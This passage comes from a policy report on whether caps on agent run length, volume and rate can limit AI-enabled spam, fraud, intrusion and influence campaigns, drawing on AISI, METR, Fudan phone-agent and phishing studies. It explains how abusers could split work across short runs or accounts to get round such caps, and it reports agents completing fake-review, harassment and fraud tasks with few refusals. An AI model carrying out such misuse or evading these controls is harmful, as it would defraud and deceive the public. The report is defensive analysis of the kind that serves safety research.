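If a sequence scores −1 or lower, every sequence within a distance of 1 must therefore be acceptable. Osogami's simplest rule defines distance as the difference in length, so evidence about sequences of 49 actions extends to sequences of 50. But any two sequences of 50 actions then have a distance of zero, so the inequality gives them the same score, even if one books a restaurant and the other empties a bank account. Osogami mentions finer measures that compare the actions themselves. These would avoid this problem, but a regulator could then approve only sequences that resemble tested ones, rather than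 every sequence of 50 actions.

Spam is a separate difficulty because the 101st email is no worse than the 100th. A regulator looking for the action that turns a safe sequence into a catastrophe would never find one, and could approve ten million emails one at a time. The regulator could limit the total harm instead, but that would be a volume cap and would not need the argument from *T* − 1 to *T*.

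### Which actions to count

Osogami leaves open which actions should count towards the limit. The count could include everything, or only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software or contact with people, and not the agent's internal reasoning.

What counts as an action can matter more than the number in the cap. An agent might use six steps per email: finding the recipient, reading about them, writing a draft, checking it, sending it and recording the result. A cap of 50 actions then allows eight emails if every step counts, or 50 if only sending does. If the agent can start a program that emails a list of 10,000 people, a single action could send all the emails.

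Osogami would probably object to that program because, on this view, an agent whose possible actions are too open-ended to check individually is not ready for deployment. Applied strictly, this would rule out coding agents that write and run their own programs, and with them a large amount of ordinary work. Developers would also propose the method for counting actions. Osogami expects this to encourage definitions that let agents do useful tasks, but it equally encourages developers to pack as much as possible into one action.

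### Several agents at once

Ten agents with a limit of 50 actions each can take 500 in total. Osogami therefore extends the rule from sequences to "action graphs", which record the actions of several agents and how they depend on one another. A graph of *N* actions is acceptable once all graphs of *N* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable. If one controller directs the agents, it can count their actions. Agents that cooperate without a controller would have to report their actions to each other.

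If a regulator could put all the actions behind a mailing of 10,000 emails into one graph, a horizon cap of 50 steps would in effect become a cap on volume. The mailing takes 60,000 steps, or six per email, so it would have to stop after eight emails.

But separate runs that each mail a few addresses need not exchange results, so their actions may not form a single graph. Only the spammer knows that the runs belong together, and the spammer has no reason to report it.

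Osogami offers no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. Stein's example of a flooded emergency line could arise this way if thousands of people asked their agents to call it during a storm. Each agent would make only one call, with no controller directing it and no information about the others, so a horizon cap on each agent would not prevent this. The line's operator is better placed to limit the calls because it receives all of them.

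### A cap of 50 steps

Repetitive and connected work differ most clearly under a fixed cap. The table assumes that every step counts toward the cap and that the operator can start a new run whenever one ends.

| Task | Steps without a cap | Runs needed | What the next run needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 emails at six steps each | 60,000 | 1,250 | Where to resume in the address list |
| Network intrusion | 200 | At least 4 | What earlier runs found, what access they gained and what to do next |
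| Long confidence fraud | 200 | At least 4 | The conversation so far and the false identity |

Eight emails take 48 steps, which leaves two steps in each run for finding and updating the place in the list. The spammer loses almost nothing, though if a run fails, the next one may have to repeat up to eight emails.

The intrusion needs three restarts even if reading and writing notes takes no steps. If each later run spent half its steps catching up, the job would take seven runs and 350 steps. Each handover also risks losing information. If one handover in ten lost something essential, all three would succeed only 73% of the time (0.9³). The fraud is easier to resume because much of what the agent needs is already in its messages with the victim.

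Skilled design can make these losses small. Nijkamp and colleagues built their ten-day agent so that nothing important existed only in the model's working memory. The agent began each new session by reading a saved summary, the standing instructions and the current plan. It completed the research task despite 47 memory resets. This was one project with a cooperative owner, so it shows that long work can survive repeated restarts, but not how often it would.

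A restart costs more if a person really has to approve it. At five seconds each, 1,250 approvals would take about an hour and three quarters. At $15 an hour, this adds a quarter of a cent to each email, more than 300 times what an email from the Storm botnet earned. The added cost would hardly affect the more profitable campaign described earlier, with its margin of 6.25 cents per message. The approver must also be someone other than the spammer, or at least someone the spammer cannot replace with software.

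### What happens when researchers vary the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much agents gain from longer runs. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than cyber tests usually allow. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They compared models released before November 2025 with models released that month.

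Both groups of models solved more tasks with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A cap at 10 million would have prevented those successes, as long as the attacker could not continue in another run.

The gains were roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the budget adding about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a little over five points per doubling. Halving the larger budget would therefore lower the success rate only to about 25%, so a cap would have to be very tight to make such an attack rare.

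Repeated attempts weaken the cap further. The 50 million tokens for one long run would also cover 25 runs of 2 million. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, which is better than the single long run. But repeated attempts at the same task are unlikely to be independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives some evidence of this. On tasks near the limit of its ability, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so repetition helps only with the last group.

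Longer runs were fairly cheap, with AISI's attempts costing about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Anthropic's lowest monthly spending limit, $500, would cover about 50 attempts at the average price. As the budget grew, the cost per success fell at first and later rose, as agents spent more time on attempts that had already gone wrong. An attacker watching costs would therefore stop many runs even without a cap, and a cap above that stopping point would change little.

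These experiments tested a limit that ended the attempt, not one that interrupted an agent and let its operator start another with the saved notes. However, AISI's long runs used a tool that condensed earlier work so that the model could continue beyond its normal memory. Those agents were therefore already working partly from summaries, much as a restarted agent would.

AISI has also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Each step is a stage of the attack that may require many actions by the agent. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished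 the range in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten.

Agents still find connected attacks harder than isolated ones. *RangeFactory* (2026) used agents to build 1,148 test networks containing 287 distinct chains of attack. Agents were substantially more successful at an early break-in than at carrying an attack through several machines. A horizon cap would make connected attacks harder still, though the AISI results suggest that agents are getting better at them.

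There is less evidence from ordinary work. AISI cautions that METR's results may not show the same continued gains for all software tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The task already had a highly optimised solution. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. METR estimated the budget at which agents and people would achieve equal improvements. This ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model, and above it people were better value. If that pattern is common, a generous spending cap would remove some of the least productive agent work. But this was one unusually demanding task, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain.

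### What METR's time horizons measure

METR's best-known measure is also called a time horizon, but it describes how difficult a task is rather than how long an agent runs. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the expert time at which the predicted chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon is likely to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Agents typically work several times faster than the expert. An agent four times as fast could finish a task that takes an expert four hours within a one-hour limit on running time.

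METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, a level at which METR considers measurements from that set of tasks unreliable. Newer models have since been released. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reproduces Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, derived it from a broader capability index rather than by testing the models on METR's tasks.

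METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

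The trend in AI time horizons appears more reliable than the individual horizon figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that multiplying the human time by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

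Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software. Data from real work partly support this. Naam calculates from company data that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. An agent that fails half the time may be useless to an employer, but reliability matters less to many attackers, because an intruder who can easily try again may need only one success.

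Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's results from a cyber version of the measure, which capped models at 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's experiments with larger token budgets suggest that these task lengths would have been longer without the cap.

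These measurements have little bearing on mass emailing. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people or agents could easily divide them up. By the same reasoning, sending 10,000 emails is a short task done 10,000 times. Longer time horizons help a spammer only if each email requires harder work, but they help an intruder directly.

### Which of the four harms a horizon cap can reach

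Limits on how long an agent may run have almost no effect on spam or credential stuffing, because both are easy to split into short runs. Ordinary software can also make the login attempts in credential stuffing without an agent.

An influence campaign needs more continuity, because its accounts have to keep their identities and follow a common plan. But an operator can store the identities and the plan in a file, and each post is still a short task. A horizon cap might interrupt an agent managing the whole campaign, without limiting how many accounts posted or how often.

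Fraud is the only one of the four that a horizon cap could meaningfully limit, and only where it depends on long contact with a victim. Mass-mailed fraud can be split into short runs as easily as spam can. For a romance or investment fraud, the cap would have to count the whole relationship, because a count that restarted each session would rarely interrupt the fraud. A model provider might be able to do this, because an agent's software has to send the model the earlier messages, or a summary of them, when it resumes a conversation. The provider could check whether they continue a case that had already reached its limit. Someone other than the fraudster would then need to review the case. The same rule would stop long conversations between businesses and their customers, so the provider would need enough reviewers for those too.

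## Experiments on agents that repeat small harmful acts

One operator can easily split spam, fake reviews and mass-mailed fraud into short runs, so the damage they can do depends mostly on how many small acts their agents finish in a day. Sun and colleagues at Fudan University tested this on real phones in a June 2026 study. A phone-use agent runs in the same loop as a browser agent, but it reads screenshots and responds with taps, swipes or text. Because it uses the same screen as a person, it can reach functions that companies do not open to outside programs.

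The team collected 144 cases of misuse, based on six Chinese laws and regulations and 34 official sources describing violations. It turned these into 1,381 instructions for 27 apps, covering harassment, false information, fraud, fake reviews and other abuse. Some cases, such as posts that discourage marriage, would be lawful in many countries.

In a single-step test, the team gave agents all 1,381 instructions to see whether they refused at the first step. In a trajectory test of 144 tasks, the team showed agents screenshots from a correct run one at a time. An agent failed as soon as its next action differed from the recorded one. Five agents also attempted 50 of these tasks on a physical phone.

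| Agent | Completed on the phone | Refused on the phone | Seconds per task | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | 96% | 0% | 88.8 | Runs locally |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 86% | 14% | 319.5 | $0.215 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 78% | 20% | 271.8 | $0.0375 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 78% | 0% | 58.2 | Runs locally |
| GPT-5.4-medium | 6% | 76% | 204.0 | $0.121 |

The two agents that never refused are open models that anyone can download, and GUI-Owl fits on one consumer graphics card. The costs given for the other three are probably high, because each is 30 times the cost of a single step, which assumes that a run uses its whole step budget.

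Trajectory scores were much lower (48.6% for GUI-Owl, for example), but they understate what agents can do. In 113 of the 250 attempts on the phone, the agent completed a task it had failed in the trajectory test, apparently because it took a different route.

In the phone experiment, a person approved every action before the phone carried it out and withheld the final step of anything harmful, such as pressing "send". Runs stopped after 30 steps, and a bulk task, such as reporting many posts, counted as complete once the agent had done two relevant acts. The experiment therefore shows that agents can begin a bulk job, but not whether they could continue for 500 reports. It also provides little evidence of how quickly platforms would block them, since the harmful posts never went out.

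### Acts that are harmless once

A single like, complaint to a moderator or good review is ordinary behaviour, but several hundred from the same party can mislead shoppers or bury a rival in complaints. Sun and colleagues call this "emergent" misuse, because the harm comes from the repetition. Most of their examples fall under unfair competition, a category that includes fake reviews, fake traffic and mass reporting and made up 15.8% of the 144 cases.

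Most agents rarely refused such tasks, largely because the instructions looked like ordinary requests. In the single-step test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of harassment tasks, where the insult or threat is usually in the instruction itself, but only 5.9% of tasks that involved false information. Gemini-3.1-Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of fraud tasks.

Many of the models could still recognise misuse when asked about it. GUI-Owl identified 68.8% of the 144 misuse tasks as harmful, yet it refused none of the 144 when told to carry them out. Seed-2.0-Pro identified 82.6%, but its refusal rate at the first step was 7.5%. In the two open models whose internals the team examined, neurons that respond to harmful text were much less active when the model had to do a task than when it had to judge it. The team suggests two possible causes. Developers train these agents to operate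 screens after their safety training, and this later training may weaken the safety training. Safety training that consists of questions and answers may also carry over poorly to actions.

Some refusals came after the agent had started the task. GPT-5.4-medium refused 37.9% of instructions at the first step, but 76% of tasks when it carried them out on a phone, where it could also stop partway through. An agent that stops partway may already have done harm, for example by posting dozens of fake reviews.

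In the trajectory test, most agents had their lowest success rate on unfair competition, the category that depends most on scale. Seed-2.0-Pro succeeded at 8.3% of these tasks and AutoGLM-Phone at 13.9%. Filing a report or placing a fake order takes more menus than posting a comment. Fraud was the easiest category for almost every agent. Because the trajectory test is so strict, the low rates for unfair competition are weak evidence that review sites are safe.

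Sun and colleagues tried several defences:

- A separate small model that read only the instruction caught all 144 misuse tasks. It also flagged 11.1% of 144 ordinary tasks, which would annoy a lot of honest users.
- Asking the agent to review its own output raised Seed-2.0-Pro's refusal rate from 8.3% to 95.1%, but took about 2.7 times as long and used 2.7 times as many tokens. The same method raised AutoGLM-Phone's rate only from zero to 4.9%.
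- Strengthening the relevant neurons raised GUI-Owl's refusal rate from zero to between 62% and 65%, with a small loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

None of these measures helps against someone who runs an open model on their own hardware and controls all of its software. The team also considers coordinated review manipulation and fake traffic largely unsolved. These are difficult to stop partly because a detector that reads one instruction at a time cannot tell whether a request to like a post went to one phone or to 500.

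### What one phone can do in a day

The researchers also did the 50 phone tasks by hand and took 78 seconds on average. Their time and GUI-Owl's give a rough estimate of capacity for a phone that runs all day and a person who works eight hours:

phone: 86,400 seconds ÷ 58.2 ≈ 1,480 tasks a day

person: 28,800 seconds ÷ 78 ≈ 370 tasks a day

At its 78% success rate, GUI-Owl would succeed in about 1,160 of the 1,480 attempts. Most of its advantage comes from working around the clock, which triples its output, while its greater speed adds about a third.

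A cap of 370 tasks a day would cut the phone's output by three quarters and would rarely affect anyone who works by hand. Using four phones, each with its own account, would restore the original output. The three extra accounts would cost 78 cents in total at the average American price, so the phones would be the main expense.

With a tighter cap on each account, an attacker needs many more accounts but no more phones. If the platform allows each account 50 tasks a day, the agent uses up one allowance in about 49 minutes, so a single phone could work through the allowances of 30 accounts in a day. If the platform applied the same cap to each device, the attacker would need 30 phones to do the same work, which would cost much more.

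The 370-task cap would not affect slower agents. Gemini-3.1-Pro could attempt about 270 tasks a day on one phone, at a cost of up to $58, and Seed-2.0-Pro could attempt about 320 for up to $12. The model's price limits these agents more than a cap set at human speed, but running GUI-Owl costs only the electricity and the hardware.

These figures are closer to an upper limit for this agent than to a forecast, because they assume that it keeps up its test speed all day, that nobody has to approve its actions and that no platform blocks it.

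### Making agents pay to get in

A website can also slow agents down by making them do work for each visit. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the old idea of making email senders spend computing time. Ordinary computing puzzles are easy for anyone with fast processors or a network of hijacked machines, so a reasoning gate instead sets a word puzzle that forces the agent's language model to produce a lot of text, which takes time and costs money.

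Each puzzle is a list of clues, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. In one easy example, the clues are the ancient epic about the siege of Troy (Iliad), the layering of social classes (stratification), the simplest straight figure in geometry (line), the immersive research method of anthropologists (ethnography), and the study of human society (sociology), so the hidden word is "isles". Harder puzzles have ten or more clues from a wider range of subjects.

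The website prepares its puzzles in advance. A language model writes the clues from random words and subjects, and a second check confirms that the puzzle has a solution. When an agent asks for access, the site sends it several puzzles, compares the answers with the stored words and admits the agent if enough match. Checking an answer takes almost no computation.

Kumar and colleagues compared the number of tokens an agent used to solve a puzzle correctly with the number the site's model used to write it. On the hardest set, o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write a puzzle, and DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 to solve one. The researchers reported this ratio as 9.2 to 1. The average ratio was 6.4 to 1 for models that reason at length before answering and 5.2 to 1 for other models.

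These ratios affect whether the website can afford the scheme, but whether the gates deter an attacker depends on how much the attacker earns per visit. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, the reasoning models used an average of 4,400 tokens, which would cost 4.4 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Paying that much per message would have ended the Storm botnet's pharmacy spam, which earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email. The more profitable campaign in the worked example would still keep 1.85 cents of its 6.25-cent margin. In one version of the scheme, an agent that passes the gate has access for the rest of the session. If it sends 50 messages, the cost falls to less than a tenth of a cent per message.

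The gates also take time, so they work partly as a rate cap. Agents passed them in all ten attempts under each of four set-ups. Average times ranged from 17 seconds, for o3 over a direct software connection, to 4 minutes 50 seconds, for the same model using a web page. If an agent had to wait that long before every task on the phone, its 1,480 daily attempts would fall to about 1,150 with the shorter delay or 250 with the longer one.

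People found the puzzles much harder. Only two of ten participants got in without internet access and six of ten with it, and they took about 11 minutes. A site that used reasoning gates would need another way in for people. Kumar and colleagues suggest a login or proof of a genuine device, though abusers would presumably try that route too.

Among agents, weak ones have the most trouble with the puzzles. o3 solved 61% of the mixed puzzles and GPT-4o 37%, while two small open models solved 7% and 4%. GUI-Owl is not much larger than these two, so puzzle gates might stop the nearly free local agents that no model provider can cap, at least until their operators pay for a stronger model. The gates would just as readily stop an honest person whose agent runs on a home computer. A site can choose easier puzzles, but this also makes access cheaper for abusers.

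Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the gates are still too expensive for small websites to run and increase energy use on both sides. They leave open how attackers with ample resources would respond and how the delays would affect a wide range of users. Another limitation is that they tested models from 2025 and earlier. If newer models solve the same puzzles with fewer tokens, entry becomes cheaper for everyone unless the site makes the puzzles harder.

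### Quotas that depend on the task

In their 2025 study of browser agents, Shapira and colleagues recommend a more flexible limit, in which the agent's software would estimate from the user's instruction how much work a task should take and allow a matching number of actions. An agent asked to summarise a web page would then have to stop if it began posting comments or visiting unrelated sites.

Shapira and colleagues placed an image on a test website with text suggesting that more information would appear if the agent kept refreshing the page. The agent, OpenOperator, did so for several minutes and then crashed. An action quota would plausibly have ended the loop earlier, but they did not test one.

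They argue that quotas stop endless loops, make abuse harder to sustain and bring odd behaviour to someone's attention. But a quota cannot prevent a single damaging action, and a strict one interferes with exploratory or many-step work. They also suggest blocking repeated actions within a task, though they expect that attackers could sometimes get around this and that it would hinder honest work that involves retries.

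All of this is meant to protect an honest user from a hostile web page. It does much less when the user is the abuser. If someone asks for 500 fake reviews, an honest estimate of the task's size would allow all 500, just as it would allow a business to send 500 invoices. The quota therefore restricts bulk automation fairly little, because it is set without checking the user's purpose.

### How often a message works

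Caps limit abuse much less when each message earns the attacker more, and several trials have measured how often people respond to messages written by AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early one, with 101 volunteers recruited through flyers and mailing lists at universities. Phishing emails try to get the recipient to open a harmful link or give up a password, and "spear phishing" tailors them to the person. For about half of the volunteers, a software tool searched the web for information about them and wrote a tailored email. Of those who received fully automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

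Each automated email cost about four cents in model use. The team took 34 minutes to research a target and write an email by hand.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, found a much lower click rate among 108 older volunteers. They sent 268 AI-written emails, one to three per person, and 12 people clicked, which is 11% of the people but only 4.5% of the emails. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, so they may have been unusually careful. No comparison group received emails written by people, so the trial cannot show how much difference AI made.

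The gap between 11% and 4.5% also suggests capping how often a stranger may contact the same recipient. If each person had received only one email, at the same success rate, about five people would have clicked instead of 12. Such a cap could therefore protect each recipient quite well, although an attacker could send the spare emails to other people.

Neither trial measured how much money the attacks would make, so Heiding and colleagues estimated it. They assumed that a successful attack earns $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, the median rate at which clicks on legitimate marketing become sales. They also accounted for a limit much like a volume cap. Spam filters tend to block web domains that send too many emails, and marketers advise sending no more than about 100 from each domain. A new domain costs around $1, so the limit adds about one cent to the cost of each email.

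The next table applies these assumptions to both trials, at a writing cost of four cents per email, and compares them with Storm's spam, which cost nothing to write.

| Campaign | Average revenue per email | Emails a $1 domain must send to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam, 2008 | $0.000008 | About 127,000 |
| Older volunteers, 2025 | $0.14 | 10 |
| University volunteers, 2024 | $1.72 | 1 |

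A limit of 100 emails per domain would make Storm's spam unprofitable, because each domain would bring in less than a tenth of a cent before it had to be replaced. For the other two campaigns, the same limit would be a minor expense. One would become unprofitable only if the limit fell below ten emails. The other would stay profitable under any limit short of a ban, because its average email earns more than a domain costs. As in the profit model, a higher yield per action lowers the break-even cap.

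The conversion rate is the weakest part of the calculation. The lowest rate that Heiding and colleagues considered for any legitimate industry was 0.6% of clicks leading to a payment. At that rate, the emails to older volunteers would bring in 3.7 cents each and lose money even without a cap.

Caps limit abuse somewhat more when an attacker has to recover development costs. Heiding and colleagues valued the work of building their tool at $16,120. Under their middle assumption, an attacker would have to target about 10,200 people to recover that amount. The limit per domain would not prevent this, because the 102 domains needed cost $102 in total. A limit of 500 emails per person, if anyone could enforce it, would leave the attacker far short of recovering the development cost. Coding agents have probably made such tools much cheaper to build since 2024, which lowers the number of targets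 an attacker needs.

Personalisation is one way to make each message more effective. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants rated AI-written spear-phishing messages, and in 36.9% of the 1,436 ratings they said they would open the link. Each of three increases in personalisation raised the odds of that answer by an estimated 28%, so the odds were about twice as high for the most personal messages as for the least personal. These are stated intentions, and people may behave differently with a real inbox.

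Tailored messages also require more preparation, and a cap on that preparation might do more good. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated about 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people, without sending any. They found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough for a model. Preparing 1,000 such emails, each for a different person, would thus mean reading at least 10,000 posts, so an agent could reach a social network's limit on reading well before a mail service's limit on sending. The reading limit would also affect researchers and others who collect public posts for lawful reasons.

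Romance fraud earns far more per victim. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 volunteers text two partners for a week. Each volunteer believed both were people, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 did so for the agent and four for the person.

The trial was small, and installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial can't be used to estimate how many strangers would answer an opening message. The human partners had six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice.

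Gressel and colleagues also tested three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance scams, and none correctly identified any of them. The simulated conversations had 30 to 50 turns a day. If half of those turns came from the scammer, a cap of 50 messages a day would limit each account to two or three victims at a time.

That would hardly deter a criminal group. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around such operations, and heard that profiles set up with bought identities often cost $70 to $100. That is hundreds of times the average American price of a verification code, but victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A group that took $10,000 from one victim could pay for at least a hundred profiles.

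The interviews suggest that labour limits these groups more than accounts do. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built their trust, mostly through scripted text conversations that an agent could take over. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than model access, and that senior specialists always handled the final stage, in which the victim hands over money. Cheaper models could replace many of the workers who find victims and build trust, but the number of victims a group could rob would still depend partly on how many specialists it had.

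## What happened when platforms capped messages, posts and accounts

Several platforms have limited bulk actions by users, and some have reported what happened next. These cases involve real spammers rather than estimates or volunteers, but they are harder to interpret because companies often change several things at once and choose which figures to release.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

After rumours on WhatsApp led to mob killings in India, the company began testing a limit on forwarding in July 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that users could forward a message to 20 chats at once, or five in India. WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit worldwide in January 2019, saying in a statement quoted by Nieman Lab that the test had "significantly reduced" forwarding. In April 2020, WhatsApp (2020) said the earlier limit had reduced total forwards by 25%. It also announced that messages already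 forwarded many times could now be sent to only one chat at a time. The number of these "highly forwarded" messages then fell by 70%, according to a company statement in The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020).

The limit applies to each act of forwarding, so it doesn't cap the rate or total number of forwards. Someone who wants to reach 20 chats can forward the same message four times. The repetition is a nuisance for people who forward things out of habit but hardly hinders software.

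The 25% fall is much smaller than the cut in the limit, which went from 20 chats to five in most countries. Presumably most people already forwarded messages to five chats or fewer, so the cap affected only the heaviest users.

The 70% fall is harder to credit to the cap alone. WhatsApp said forwarding had increased significantly in the first weeks of the pandemic, shortly before the change (MacRumors, 2020). Some of that increase would probably have faded without the cap. WhatsApp was also testing a button that let users search the web for a forwarded message's claims.

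Neither figure measures harm. MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) points out that WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. The company therefore could not tell whether false rumours fell by more or less than jokes and useful advice.

In the 2018 test, India had a tighter forwarding limit than other countries, but a larger drop in forwarding there would not clearly be due to that limit. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* announced that India would also lose the quick-forward button beside photos and videos. Before the test, Indians already forwarded more than people in any other country.

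### Whether a forwarding limit delays a message or stops it

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the limits in a simulation. They collected images from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, and linked groups that had a member in common. In the simulation, one random user starts with a message. Everyone in a group that receives it is exposed, and each exposed user may forward it to as many groups as the limit allows.

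A forwarding limit of five slowed the spread of messages by up to a factor of 100 compared with WhatsApp's original limit of 256, but highly viral messages still reached the whole network.

A simple example shows why. Suppose each group has 50 members and one in every 100 people who see the message forwards it.

| Groups per forward | People reached by each forwarder | New forwarders | Steps until about a million people are forwarding |
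|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 250 | 2.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | Never, because the message dies out |

A limit only delays the message as long as each forwarder produces more than one other. If the number falls below one, the message dies out. WhatsApp's one-chat limit could have that effect, but it applies only to messages that have already spread widely. (Real groups also overlap, so a message reaches fewer new people at each step than in the example.)

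Delay is still useful if people lose interest in the meantime. About 80% of the images in the study disappeared from the groups within two days. But the delay a limit causes varies widely. When de Freitas Melo and colleagues added realistic delays between posts to the simulation with a limit of five, one version exposed 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes. A message took about two days to reach half of the Brazilian users, and more than two weeks to reach 80% of the Indonesian ones. The team found more automated, spam-like posting in the Indian groups, where images spread fastest. Fact-checkers may therefore have only a few hours to respond when software spreads a message, even under a cap that would give them two weeks if people were spreading it.

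The study covers only public groups, and its results depend on how likely users are to forward a message, which the team had to assume. The team recommended using the delay to identify suspect messages and temporarily restrict their forwarding.

### Messages that nobody answers

WhatsApp has since tried a limit aimed more directly at spam. The Express Tribune's *WhatsApp to limit unanswered messages in spam crackdown* (2025) reported that the company was testing monthly limits, which vary by country, on messages to people who do not reply. According to Storyboard18, a sender who reaches the limit can't message such people again until the next month but can keep messaging people who do reply.

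A cap that counts only unanswered messages is tighter for senders whom people ignore. If the cap is 100 unanswered messages a month, a spammer who gets one answer per 100 messages could send about 101 messages, while someone whose friends answer nine in ten could send 1,000.

The limit would probably do less against romance fraud, because a conversation stops counting toward it once the victim replies. It could also restrict honest notices that people have little reason to answer, such as the water company's warning. WhatsApp had not disclosed its thresholds when it announced the test, and the reports were published too early to include results.

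WhatsApp also offers companies a separate service for bulk messages. According to Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform*, the service's daily limit now applies to a company's whole portfolio of phone numbers rather than to each number, so a business with 20 numbers no longer has 20 allowances. The system is also tiered. A number can qualify to send 1,000 messages a second only if its portfolio has no daily limit and the number has already messaged at least 100,000 people.

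### Twitter's limits on following and posting

In April 2019, Twitter cut the number of accounts a user could follow each day from 1,000 to 400. Spammers often follow many people, hoping some will follow back, then unfollow them and start again. The company told Engadget (2019) that a high daily limit contributed to this "follower churn".

Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, said that a limit of 400 follows a day would make spam accounts less effective, slower and more expensive to run (TheCable, 2019). This was a prediction rather than a measured result. Even if spam had fallen afterwards, the limit might not have been the cause, because Twitter was also restricting how outside software could use the site (BetaNews, *Twitter slashes the number of users you can follow each day*, 2019). Gizmodo (2019) described the limit as a compromise between stopping spam and burdening ordinary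 users.

The earlier profit formula suggests that the cut raised spammers' costs, but from a very low level. If an account costs $0.26 and survives for ten days, buying it adds 0.0026 cents to the cost of each follow at the old limit and 0.0065 cents at the new one. A spammer following 10,000 people in a day needs 25 accounts instead of ten, which costs an extra $3.90. The new limit may have been more effective if Twitter could detect groups of accounts with the same owner, since 25 accounts are presumably harder to hide than ten.

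An archived Twitter help page from January 2021 lists further limits of 2,400 posts and 1,000 direct messages a day. Twitter split the posting limit into smaller limits for periods of about half an hour, so no one could use it all at once. On the page, Twitter says the limits reduce strain on its systems and does not mention spam. In the Fudan experiments, the fastest phone agent could attempt about 1,480 tasks a day, so even an agent posting around the clock would have stayed well under the posting limit.

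### Gmail and Yahoo's rules for bulk senders

In 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring more of large senders, rather than limiting how much mail anyone could send. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* announced the policy in October 2023. It applies to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must authenticate their mail by proving that it comes from the domain it claims to come from, offer an easy way to unsubscribe, and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Weatherbed (2023) explained in The Verge that Google had previously only recommended the 0.3% limit.

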